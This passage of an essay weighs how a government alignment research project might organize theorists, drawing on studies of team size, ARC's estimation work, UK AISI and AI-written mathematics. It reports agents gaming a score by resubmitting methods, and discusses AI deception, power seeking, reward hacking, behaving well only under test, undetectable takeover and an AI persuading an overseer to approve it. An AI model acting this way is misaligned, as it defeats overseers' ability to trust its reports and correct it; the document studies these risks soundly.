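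Missing data cause another distortion. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, checked 100 such papers and found that 93 did have references in the original document. They were criticizing a different claim, that science as a whole has become less disruptive, and the researchers who had made it replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the decline remains without these papers. The error could still exaggerate small teams' advantage in older data, because the faulty records are concentrated in decades when teams were smaller.

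Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defended the original result against Petersen's group in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. They reproduced the positive effect and traced it to the decision to count citations for only five years. When they kept the same adjustments but counted citations for ten years or more, the advantage of small teams returned. They argue that work by small teams often takes that long to find readers. Flexner's examples from the history of physics had similar delays.

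Two papers from October 2026 have reopened the question. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until every team size had the same spread of reference counts. Larger teams then scored higher on the standard disruption index, even when citations were counted over thirty years. They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores. The mean score on this index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index also ranks prizewinning and other celebrated papers above ordinary ones far more reliably than the standard index does.

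Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new index scores nearly every important paper as disruptive. The sodium paper by Davis and others scores −0.55 on the standard index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel Prize papers with negative scores on the standard index, 106 have positive scores on the new one.

Giving every reference equal weight can make a paper that mainly extended a famous result look highly disruptive. Suppose 100 later papers cite a new paper, and 80 of them also cite its famous predecessor. Another 20 papers cite the predecessor but not the new paper. Compared with that predecessor, the new paper scores (20 − 80) / 120 = −0.5. Suppose the new paper also has nine obscure references, each cited by only 4 of the 100 later papers. Compared with any of these, it scores (96 − 4) / 100 = 0.92. The average of the ten scores is 0.78.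 Huang and Xie also define a version that gives more weight to references with more citations, which would put this paper at about −0.06, but their reported results use equal weights.

Lin, Yang and Wu then compared papers with equal numbers of references. Papers by larger teams were still more likely to be among the 5 percent with the lowest standard scores. This supports half of the original claim, that large teams develop existing ideas, but it does not show that small teams are more likely to write the most disruptive papers.

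| Study | Papers | How the researchers measured disruption | Result for larger teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | About 42 million | Standard index, all later citations | Much less disruptive by rank |
| Petersen and colleagues | 7.8 million | Standard index over five years, adjusted for references and citations | Slightly more disruptive |
| Lin and colleagues (2025) | 1.9 million | Similar adjustments, up to 25 years of citations | Less disruptive after ten years or more |
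| Huang and Xie | 47 million | One reference at a time, equal weights | More disruptive |
| Lin and colleagues (2026) | 9.4 million | Standard index, equal numbers of references | More often strongly developmental |

The direction of the effect evidently depends on choices that reasonable people make differently, so a planner should not use it to decide the size of a theory group.

### Comparing scientists with themselves

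Large teams may also attract different people than small teams do, so a better design compares papers by the same scientist. When Wu and colleagues did this and also controlled for subject, nearly two thirds of the effect remained.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, made the most careful comparison of this kind. They had no part in the original study or in Petersen's criticism of it. Their sample was 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, mostly in biology and medicine, all with complete reference lists. They first ran 320 versions of the analysis, covering the choices the two sides disagreed on, and in 222 of them small teams had a statistically significant advantage. They then kept the 60 versions they considered defensible, all of which compared authors with themselves, adjusted for citations and counted those citations for at least ten years.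 In 58 of the 60, larger teams were less disruptive.

Going from two authors to seven lowered disruption by only about 5 percent of a standard deviation, while the gap between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile was about 30 percent. Leibel and Bornmann conclude that for practical purposes small and large teams contribute about equally. They also warn that small teams may be more common in countries or institutions that support risky research, in which case that support, rather than team size, would explain even this small difference. Scientists also choose their collaborators to suit the project, so even comparing papers by the same scientist does not isolate the effect of team size.

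A result about funding bears more directly on protection. Wu and colleagues looked at papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies, and found that small teams with this support were no more disruptive than large ones. Reviewers may prefer cautious proposals, applicants may write cautious proposals because they expect this, or teams may feel bound to the plans they proposed. Agencies may also simply have chosen teams that were already working on established problems, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations. But if proposals are part of the cause, a government program could hire small groups and lose the benefit by making them apply for grants.

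The Air Force competitions that Howell and colleagues studied are the closest thing to an experiment on freedom. But the applicants were small firms doing applied work, so the results do not show how a mathematician would respond to ten years of steady money.

A sudden change from outside can test a whole arrangement. The breakup of the Bell System is a promising case because it was caused by an antitrust suit rather than by the theorists running short of ideas. A fair study would compare their later work with that of similar theorists at universities, and would follow both those who left and those who stayed. Otherwise, the departure of talented people would look like a drop in everyone's productivity. Noll's study after the breakup covered funding and staffing, which don't show whether individual theorists became less productive.

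Wartime research contracts are harder to use as evidence, since the government gave them to the places it already thought best. A researcher would have to compare those places with equally strong laboratories that the government passed over. The refugees of the 1930s moved because of persecution rather than because a new employer had picked them for promise, so their arrival could be evidence of what able people add to an institution. It would be much weaker evidence of what the institution adds to them, because they lost their homes, colleagues and language at the same time.

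### Single cases and averages

Historians can trace how an arrangement affected one decision. Given the dates of the implosion decision at Los Alamos, it is hard to deny that having theorists close to the Governing Board mattered there. But those dates can't be used to estimate how often a similar laboratory would have been as lucky.

The statistical studies can estimate how often something happens, but so far they have mostly compared teams by their number of authors, while the four organizations differed in who chose the problems, who paid, and who could interrupt. The statistical and historical evidence both suggest that having to promise results in advance discourages adventurous work. Funded small teams looked no more adventurous than large ones, and Shannon could not have described information theory in a plan for his wartime work.

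Part of what looks like talent in Leibel and Bornmann's comparison of authors may be the effect of a good arrangement. Individual differences were much larger than the effect of team size, which seems to support the sceptic. But an author who stayed with one employer from 2000 to 2005 wrote every paper in the sample under that employer's rules, so the measured differences between authors include any effect of those rules.

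## Whether alignment theory resembles the earlier work

Even if protection helped the theorists at the four organizations, it may not help alignment researchers, whose subject could be too different. The theorists at Los Alamos had an accepted equation for how neutrons spread and nearby experiments to expose their mistakes. Conceptual alignment research has no agreed equation, and its researchers still dispute what some of its central terms mean.

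Alignment researchers also cannot run the experiment that matters most. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, point out that nobody can safely give an advanced system the chance to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers instead have to measure things like how a system answers questions about honesty, and judge what the results mean. Physicists had an easier time correcting their errors. Many in the nineteenth century believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 changed their minds. The mistake did little harm in the meantime. If alignment researchers wrongly judge a system to be safe, its developer may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

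### Physics, mathematics and information theory

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 and recently returned as its executive director, sees more resemblance. Simple computations sometimes give surprising results, as when simulated billiard balls gather at one end of the table. *Returning to ARC* (2026) argues that in essentially every such case, people eventually found an explanation good enough to predict the result. A neural network is also a computation, though a far larger one, so its behavior should have an explanation too. At present, though, the only way to learn how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of math problem is to run it and count.

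Christiano thinks it very likely that such explanations exist. ARC also needs a way to find them, and is betting that explaining a network's behavior is not much harder than training the network. He gives that less than even odds. The history of mathematics supports this second bet only weakly, because mathematicians found surprising facts by hand and may have noticed mainly the ones simple enough to explain.

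One commenter on Christiano's post objected that even a complete explanation of a network would not show whether the network was aligned. Whether an employee has followed a manager's intent depends on what the manager wanted, what the manager didn't know, and who else would be affected. None of these facts is inside the employee's head. The commenter also doubted that anyone could define "what the manager wanted" in general.

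Christiano's answer to a different reader suggests a way around part of this. He would ask how likely it is that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong, rather than whether a system is trying to take over. His question needs no definition of "trying", but it does not cover a takeover that investigators could not detect, and he admits that philosophical work remains.

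Shannon's work is a closer parallel than the atomic bomb project for those who expect a new formal theory of alignment. His definitions let engineers prove limits that apply to every possible code. UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* says that the concept of entropy made information theory far more tractable, and that a mathematical version of some intuitive idea about AI security might do the same for that field.

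Shannon managed this by leaving meaning out. By his measure, a true message and a false one carry the same amount of information if they are equally probable. Alignment theorists may not be able to leave meaning out, because they want AI systems to respect what people mean. Shannon's engineers could also build a code and count its errors.

Cryptography may be a fairer comparison than either. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* draws on five possible worlds that the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995, which differ in which unproved assumptions about hard problems are true. The essay describes possible worlds for alignment in the same way. In one of them, Adversaria, alignment is a security problem in which training itself produces the adversary. Nobody has proved which of Impagliazzo's worlds is ours, yet cryptographers have designed codes that people use every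 day, so theorists can evidently do useful work before they know how hard their problem is. Cryptographers do have the advantage of agreeing on what it means to break a code.

### The Alignment Research Center

ARC, based in Berkeley, has a reputation for unusually abstract work, according to a visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). It is still small. At least six people contributed to one of its recent results, and Christiano was looking for a chief of staff to take over hiring, funding and other tasks he would otherwise do himself.

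The main question at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is how to estimate the chance that a system will do something terrible without waiting for it to happen. Testing alone is not enough, because if a system does something catastrophic once in a billion uses, a million test runs have only about a 0.1 percent chance of showing it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by Mike Winer, a physicist who works with ARC, explains the alternative with an example about whole numbers.

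Suppose each number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. One way to estimate the average score is to check 10,000 numbers at random and average their scores, which would typically give an error of about 0.01. Winer's estimator instead starts from the argument that about half the scores should be positive and that knowing one number's score shouldn't help predict another's. The estimate therefore begins at zero, and checking a number changes it by only a billionth. If the scores do behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 from zero, so this estimate is about 300 times as accurate as the one from random sampling.

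ARC calls an estimator of this kind mechanistic because it never assumes that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. That matters if a system might behave well only when somebody is testing it. ARC conjectures that, for any type of network, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents the principle as a possible formal definition of understanding a network's mechanism.

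ARC has an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. It takes a description of the numbers entering the first layer (their average, their spread and finer features) and uses the weights to calculate what that description becomes at each later layer. Consider a single unit that outputs *x* when *x* is positive and zero otherwise. If its inputs follow the standard bell curve, a formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging ten thousand samples would typically give an error of about 0.006. For whole networks with random weights, ARC's algorithm gets the average output with less computation than sampling does.

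Trained networks are what matter for safety, though, and Christiano says that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest ones. Winer writes that ARC also has no clear definition of "mechanistic". ARC would like to detect when a system's output looks good for the wrong reasons, but nobody has stated this goal as a precise conjecture, and Winer cannot say how the detection would work. Christiano puts the chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. He thinks that if the approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which makes it easier to judge than much theoretical work.

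The Alignment Research Center (ARC) can share some of its work. Winer thinks outside academics could each extend the estimators to a type of computation they know well, and ARC has opened a public contest to improve its algorithm for random networks. Such work is usually easier to divide among researchers than conceptual work. But Winer thinks few people know both ARC's methods and the wider field well enough to make progress on the question of what to align a system to.

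A host would have to provide computing power, engineers to build tools, and access to models. ARC may also need to follow a model's training from the beginning. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that someone reading its code learns nothing beyond its outputs. If a network's weights were like that, a theorist who received only the finished network could never explain it. Winer proposes recording each piece of structure as training creates it, which no outside group can do for a commercial model without the developer's cooperation.

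### Theory at the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI does theory itself and pays others to do it. In a mid-2025 job advertisement, it described an alignment team that included complexity theorists and whose research was led by Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. Its Alignment Project announced grants to 60 projects in February 2026, when total funding from the government and its partners reached £27 million. If all of that went to the first 60 projects, they would get an average of £450,000 each.

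One of alignment theory's main questions is when honesty is the winning strategy in debate, where two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won. Theorists hope that it will be harder for a dishonest debater to defend a false claim than for an honest one to expose it. They might assume, for example, that the judge is wrong about a small, unknown share of questions, and ask whether a dishonest debater could steer the argument toward those questions.

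*UK AISI's Alignment Team*, an account of the agenda, describes experiments to check whether the theory applies to real models. So the theorists need machine-learning engineers and people who study human judgment. Their work has also produced a useful negative finding, with Bowkis and colleagues concluding that existing debate methods have no satisfactory way to combine many uncertain pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw.

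### AI systems that do alignment research

Plans for either kind of group could soon be out of date if AI systems learn to do the theory. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI agents can already do more practical alignment research. They gave the agents ten known failures to reduce in small, openly available models.

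| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes otherwise |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is reading |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | States, under pressure, what it has internally marked as false |
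| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of pursuing the goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and posted its score to the other agents. The score was the geometric mean, across three to five tests, of how much of the gap to perfect performance the method closed. A method that closed 40, 40 and 5 percent of the gap would score 20 percent,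 although the ordinary average is 28. An agent therefore could not do well by improving results on one test and neglecting the others. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

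The comparison was lopsided, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. It is harder to dismiss the finding that thirty runs starting from a human idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But both sets of agents had read the same human research, so this shows only that one more suggestion from a person added little.

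The experiment also depended on people having already decided what counts as failure and how to measure it. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to open-ended research, and that agents have nothing to improve when a failure is too new or rare to have a test. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Two of the three researchers were working at Anthropic, which makes the agents, so repeating the experiment elsewhere would be valuable.

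### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is closer to what theorists do, and AI systems have advanced quickly there. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) described progress on ten open problems. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. If the results are right, a success rate of roughly one in eleven would be extraordinary for research problems.

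Nobody has independently checked many of OpenAI's manuscripts. About 42 percent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that results without such a proof may contain errors. It withdrew three within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traced all three withdrawals to a sign error that broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* counted 14 more that OpenAI had revised. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or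 fixable.

OpenAI announced more results on 26 October, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a 1,147-page proof about the equations of particle physics. It has kept the long proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* also describes a problem with the company's September solution to Navier–Stokes, a famous question about fluid motion. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who study the paper are studying an argument that no computer has verified.

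### Who chooses the definitions

A computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from a definition, but somebody still has to decide whether the definition is any good. Suppose a theorist defines a safe system as one whose overseer approves of everything it does. An AI system might then correctly prove that a design is safe because it can always talk the overseer into approving, and a proof checker such as Lean would accept the proof.

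Bowkis and colleagues describe proving a theorem as a crisp task, meaning that experts can agree whether somebody has succeeded. Deciding what a result implies about a dangerous system is a fuzzy task, and human judgment about it may be systematically wrong. If developers train AI systems to do research that wins human approval, the remaining errors will be those that people are worst at noticing. Christiano similarly worries that AI systems' conceptual work may remain "slop" for some time, which would leave people as the bottleneck.

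Combining many results is one of the judgments that Bowkis and colleagues worry about most. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new system is secretly pursuing its own goals, and that each of ten studies would have an even chance of revealing this. If all ten find nothing and their errors are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,100. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all ten share a false assumption that would prevent them from detecting the problem. The chance then falls only to about 1 in 40. Anyone who overlooked the possibility of a shared assumption would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 100, even if every study were competent and every calculation correct.

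Some evidence already counts against the view that people will keep these tasks. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, human research directions did not help. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions in the October release, and suspected that the model had generated them. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked. A system that can generate good mathematical questions might also learn to produce good definitions.

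ARC's vocabulary is unfinished, so researchers could test whether AI can choose good definitions by asking a system to define what it means for an output to look good for the wrong reasons. If ARC's theorists and their critics both adopted the system's definition, and it then predicted failures in trained models that no test had revealed, it would be hard to maintain that choosing definitions requires a human. To test judgment, researchers could hide errors in a body of alignment research and see whether AI reviewers or human experts found more of them, as Bowkis and colleagues propose for studying review methods. Because people would plant the errors, even a clear win for the AI reviewers would be little evidence that they could find mistakes nobody had thought of.

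### Theorists as judges

A small group of theorists would become less valuable if AI systems passed both tests. Until then, faster proofs would probably make them more valuable, because each good definition would lead to results sooner. Amdahl's law still limits the gain, because faster proofs would not shorten the time a theorist spends choosing definitions and judging results.

Judging could easily take up all the time saved. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each of the 722 manuscripts, a group of thirty would spend 48 weeks on one release. This would be service work, like the consulting at Los Alamos. Mathematics already has a body of judges at the IAS, an independent group that advises OpenAI on how to release its results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports the group's view that the release only began the work of understanding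 the results.

A group that only judged would probably get worse at judging. People learn to recognize a bad definition largely by proposing their own and seeing them fail, and new members would have no other way to get that experience. Theorists may also become reluctant to share their best questions. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned in September that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its potential. An alignment group should mind this less than a mathematician would, since it wants the problem solved, but it could lose the slower work that shows whether the problem was the right one.

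A comment on Christiano's post is an early, small example of the judging ARC may have to do. The commenter posted an AI-written summary of a tool that could supposedly calculate the exact accuracy of one of ARC's test networks from its 432 parameters, but the code was private. To evaluate the claim, someone at ARC would have to get the code, run it, and decide whether an exact answer for one tiny network amounts to an explanation that could work for a large one.

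## Which arrangements a government alignment megaproject could adopt

By December 2026 no government had announced an alignment megaproject. One could exist in secret, as the Manhattan Project did, but most of the people it would need work for a few companies, and their colleagues would probably notice if they left together.

The United States has an AI program of megaproject size. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department leads. It has 278 projects, so the average project gets about $18 million. The projects use AI to speed up scientific research and don't work on alignment.

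The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October, is not a research program, so it is less of a megaproject than it sounds. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not function as an AI research laboratory and has 120 days to write a report, which should therefore appear around the start of February 2027. Clayton could recommend a research program. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organizations. Its charter calls for a review of AI risks and of how the government learns about breaches and hacks, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. A second task force, at the Justice Department, is not a research program either. It coordinates investigations and prosecutions that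 involve AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

Britain pays for alignment research directly, on a much smaller scale. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Companies, charities and other governments contributed to its £27 million, and OpenAI gave £5.6 million of it. The institute promised another round in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project*, also published by the institute, now says a similar program is unlikely that year. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, without specifying how much would go to alignment.

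### Theorists in the main proposals

Samuel Hammond set out an early plan in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). AI companies would have to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety, under officials from the Energy Department or NIST, the federal standards agency. The companies would train the riskiest models in secure government data centers. Outside scientists would get access to the inner workings of large models, and the government would build models more powerful than any company could profitably build, to study their dangers years in advance.

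Hammond wanted independent alignment groups, including ARC, to have significant influence over the project's priorities or even to run it. That would give theorists power but leave them less time for research, because a group as small as ARC would be supervising a program with thousands of employees. The Los Alamos scientists had already found how much research time administration could take up.

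In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location and to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He admitted that hardly anyone had worked out how to organize such a project.

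Theorists would lose a lot if they were less free to leave. The physicists at Bell Labs got their promises in 1956 largely because their colleagues kept resigning. Theorists who could not resign would need written protections before they joined.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes an organization chart with a separate team for each line of safety research, because nobody knows which will succeed. Teams could merge if one direction looked especially promising. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, and a board of experts would decide whether to resume it. Staff who disagreed with a technical decision could take it to a panel outside their own chain of command, as they can at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and could stay anonymous by sending a representative. These rules protect a theorist who objects to something, but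 they do less for one who needs three years of uninterrupted work.

The forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI* describes a hypothetical project that has tens or hundreds of billions of dollars but begins only when AGI is months or years away. Its writer doubts that even 40 highly motivated, well-funded top scientists could solve the alignment problem in a few years.

### What forty theorists would cost

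Suppose, for illustration, that a program spends $10 billion a year and employs 40 theorists at $1 million each, including salary, support staff and offices. The program could easily afford them, even at several times that cost. They would cost $40 million, or 0.4 percent of the budget. Tripling their cost would raise the share to 1.2 percent. If they stayed at the original cost but each also used $5 million worth of computing a year, the share would be 2.4 percent.

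The megaproject might still have trouble paying individuals enough. Most US civil servants cannot earn much more than $200,000 a year. A contractor can pay more, though in 2025 federal rules generally limited what it could charge the government for any one employee to less than $700,000 a year, with possible exceptions for scientists. An alignment theorist with an offer from a leading AI company may be able to earn far more, mostly in shares.

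Finding the right people is harder than paying them. Resolution, a nonprofit that does alignment theory, reports in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, made $52 million of the grant conditional on successful hiring and the need for computing power. The funder evidently had the money ready but thought Resolution might not find enough people to spend it on.

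Britain's Alignment Project received 800 applications, so many researchers want to do this work, but there may still be a shortage of theorists. Somebody has to judge which proposals are good. If two specialists spent half a day each on every application, the reading alone would take 800 working days, or more than three years for one person. The program would want those same specialists as theorists.

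The forum post also describes a lack of agreement about what the problem is. One commenter contrasted this with the Manhattan Project. Once physicists knew how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and how fast the plants could separate it, they could estimate when they would have enough by dividing the first number by the second. If a bomb needed 50 kilograms and the plants produced 5 a month, it would take ten months. Early estimates of the critical mass differed by a factor of ten, so the date was very uncertain, but physicists knew which number to measure. Alignment researchers have no such number, and a manager could not obtain one by spending $10 billion.

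The program's leaders may also give the theorists too little attention. A director who worked 2,500 hours a year and divided that time in proportion to spending would give the theorists ten hours. So it matters whether a program writes its protections for theorists into contracts and budgets or relies on a sympathetic director to remember them.

### Secrecy and who controls it

Free exchange worked at Los Alamos because the army could isolate the whole laboratory and much of what the theorists needed to know was on site. A government could build another isolated site, but the most useful information about advanced AI belongs to competing companies, which keep it from each other. Hammond would make them share it in confidence, and Aschenbrenner expected them to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president could compel them to accept government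 contracts under the Defense Production Act, but notes disagreement over whether the law would work that way in practice. Without a power like that, theorists at a secure site could talk freely to each other but would know little about the most advanced models.

Recruiting would be harder than in 1943 in one respect, because the United States now gives security clearances only to its own citizens, with limited exceptions. Peierls came to Los Alamos with the British mission, and a project today would need a similar agreement with allied governments to use their theorists. The security boundary would also have to include the theorists' AI tools, since typing a question into an outside service reveals what the group is working on to the company that runs it.

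One serious leak could end the arrangement. Managers would come under pressure to give each theorist only part of the information, as the army had originally wanted, and the theorists would then still be isolated but no longer able to exchange ideas freely.

Putting a scientist in charge of security depended on General Groves trusting Oppenheimer and being able to hold him responsible. Today, government agencies decide who gets a clearance, and a laboratory director cannot overrule them. However, someone must also decide whether a cleared person needs particular information. An agency could let a scientific director make that decision once for the whole research staff, which would restore most of the authority Oppenheimer had.

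The director's job would be dangerous. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, mainly over his past associations and his conduct as a government adviser. A director who remembers this may be stricter than a security officer would be. A government that wants free exchange would have to promise in writing not to blame the director for every leak that follows from an approved policy, and keep that promise after a scandal.

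### Keeping time for research

A separate group for long-range ideas is the easiest arrangement to copy, because a director can create one with a memorandum. At Los Alamos, though, the arrangement depended on having someone to take over Teller's urgent work. A project with 40 theorists would have few people to spare. If it split them evenly among eight lines of research, each team would have five people, and a team that lent two to an urgent evaluation would almost stop its own research.

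Another risk of merging the teams is that researchers who doubt the most promising direction would lose their team just as everyone else became confident, which is when their doubts are most useful. Guaranteeing that each team lasts a minimum time, perhaps three years, would help. But a leader in the situation Aschenbrenner describes, with ambiguous safety results and reports that China is catching up, would be strongly tempted to break the guarantee.

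A government could also reproduce the conditions behind Fry's consulting rule. The program could pay its theorists from general overhead, as Bell Labs did, so that anyone could ask them a question without a budget code. It could also leave the engineers responsible for each project.

The danger is that the program will need the theorists' approval as well as their advice. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a model pass a checkpoint only when its developers can make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. She mentions mathematical proofs as one possible kind of evidence, so theorists would be in demand.

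Suppose a project trained three models a year and required a safety case for each at four checkpoints: before the main training, after it, before internal use, and before the model gained new permissions. If each case took ten theorists six weeks, the twelve cases would take 720 theorist-weeks, or three eighths of the 1,920 available from forty theorists working 48 weeks a year. This would be worthwhile if it stopped a catastrophe, but a program that expected this much safety-case work should hire people for it. Engineers could write the cases and the board could have its own reviewers, while theorists only answered questions. But the reviewers would have to come from the same small pool of people, and some theorists would probably rather review the cases themselves than see it done badly.

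### Block funding and open publication

RAND's block funding depended on an Air Force that wanted independent advice and, for some years, had no better source of it. A government today could write an equally broad contract. The US Congress usually votes money a year at a time, but it can let an agency keep research money until it is spent. Funding the 40 theorists for five years would cost $200 million, or 2 percent of one year's program budget, so the program could afford to pay in advance.

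It is harder to stop the government changing its mind about what the money is for. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to report safety tests of large models, and the next administration revoked it in January 2025. By then, a theorist who had started a five-year problem on the day of the order would have been a quarter of the way through. The British institute's change of plan about a second round of grants was a smaller reversal, but it would have left an applicant who had spent the spring preparing just as stuck. Even a committed funder may gradually come to prefer testing and standards, because they produce something to show a minister every few months.

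Open publication worked at RAND because researchers could separate the mathematics from secret information. They could publish a paper on dynamic programming, for example, without revealing where the bombers were. US policy still favors this separation. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should use classification when it has to restrict them.

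Alignment theory is harder to separate. A method that explains how a network reaches its answers might help a competitor build a more capable one. A published test for deception might end up in the training data of the systems it is meant to test. Some of this material would have to stay secret. But if every paper needed permission, the group would lose outside evaluation of its work, and its younger members would have no publications to show future employers. The project could instead set a deadline for each review, after which the theorist may publish unless an official has given written reasons for refusing. Officials would then have to justify secrecy, though the rule could fail if they learned to refuse everything on the last day.

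### An endowed institute

The IAS relied on a private fortune that its donors could not take back. A government can similarly endow an institution, as the US Congress did in 1975 when it created a foundation for the Truman scholarships and gave it a permanent trust fund. At a 4 percent return, an institute that spent $40 million a year would need an endowment of $1 billion, a tenth of one year's budget in the illustrative program.

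Whether the money would be well spent depends on how long alignment takes. If it takes thirty years, an institute that no later government can easily close is very valuable. If the government believes, as Aschenbrenner did, that the decisive period is a few years away, the same theorists would need only $200 million for five years, and the remaining $800 million would protect them after the outcome was settled.

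An institute of this kind would also have to avoid the weakness of the IAS, whose connection to outside problems depended on von Neumann's personal interests. Each professor could have a second appointment at the main project and spend perhaps two months a year there with full access. If those appointments became voluntary, the people who most needed contact with real systems might well be the first to stop going. The project would also need somebody whose job was to read the institute's work and try to use it.

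### Legal forms in the United States

US law offers two well-tested ways to employ theorists outside the civil service. In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the buildings and equipment, and a university or company runs the laboratory under contract and employs the staff. A federally funded research and development center is a privately run organization that meets a sponsoring agency's long-term need. Los Alamos fits both definitions. RAND runs several centers of the second kind from its own premises, including the successor to its original Air Force project.

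The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing, gives these research centers unusual access to sensitive government data and to the private data of government suppliers. In return, they must avoid conflicts of interest and may not compete with ordinary companies for federal work. The agency must decide at least every five years whether to renew an agreement. These terms suit an alignment group fairly well. It could see what AI companies give the government in confidence because it would not be selling a rival product. But theorists might have to give up shares in an AI company or turn down a job offer from one.

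Neither form guarantees that theorists can choose their own problems, because the sponsor normally decides what it pays for. Federal law partly remedies this at the nuclear weapons laboratories by letting their directors spend roughly 5 to 7 percent of their budgets on research that the laboratories propose themselves. In a $10 billion program, 5 percent would be $500 million, more than twelve times the cost of the theorists. However, projects funded this way usually last no more than three years, and theorists would have to compete for the money with experimenters who can promise results sooner.

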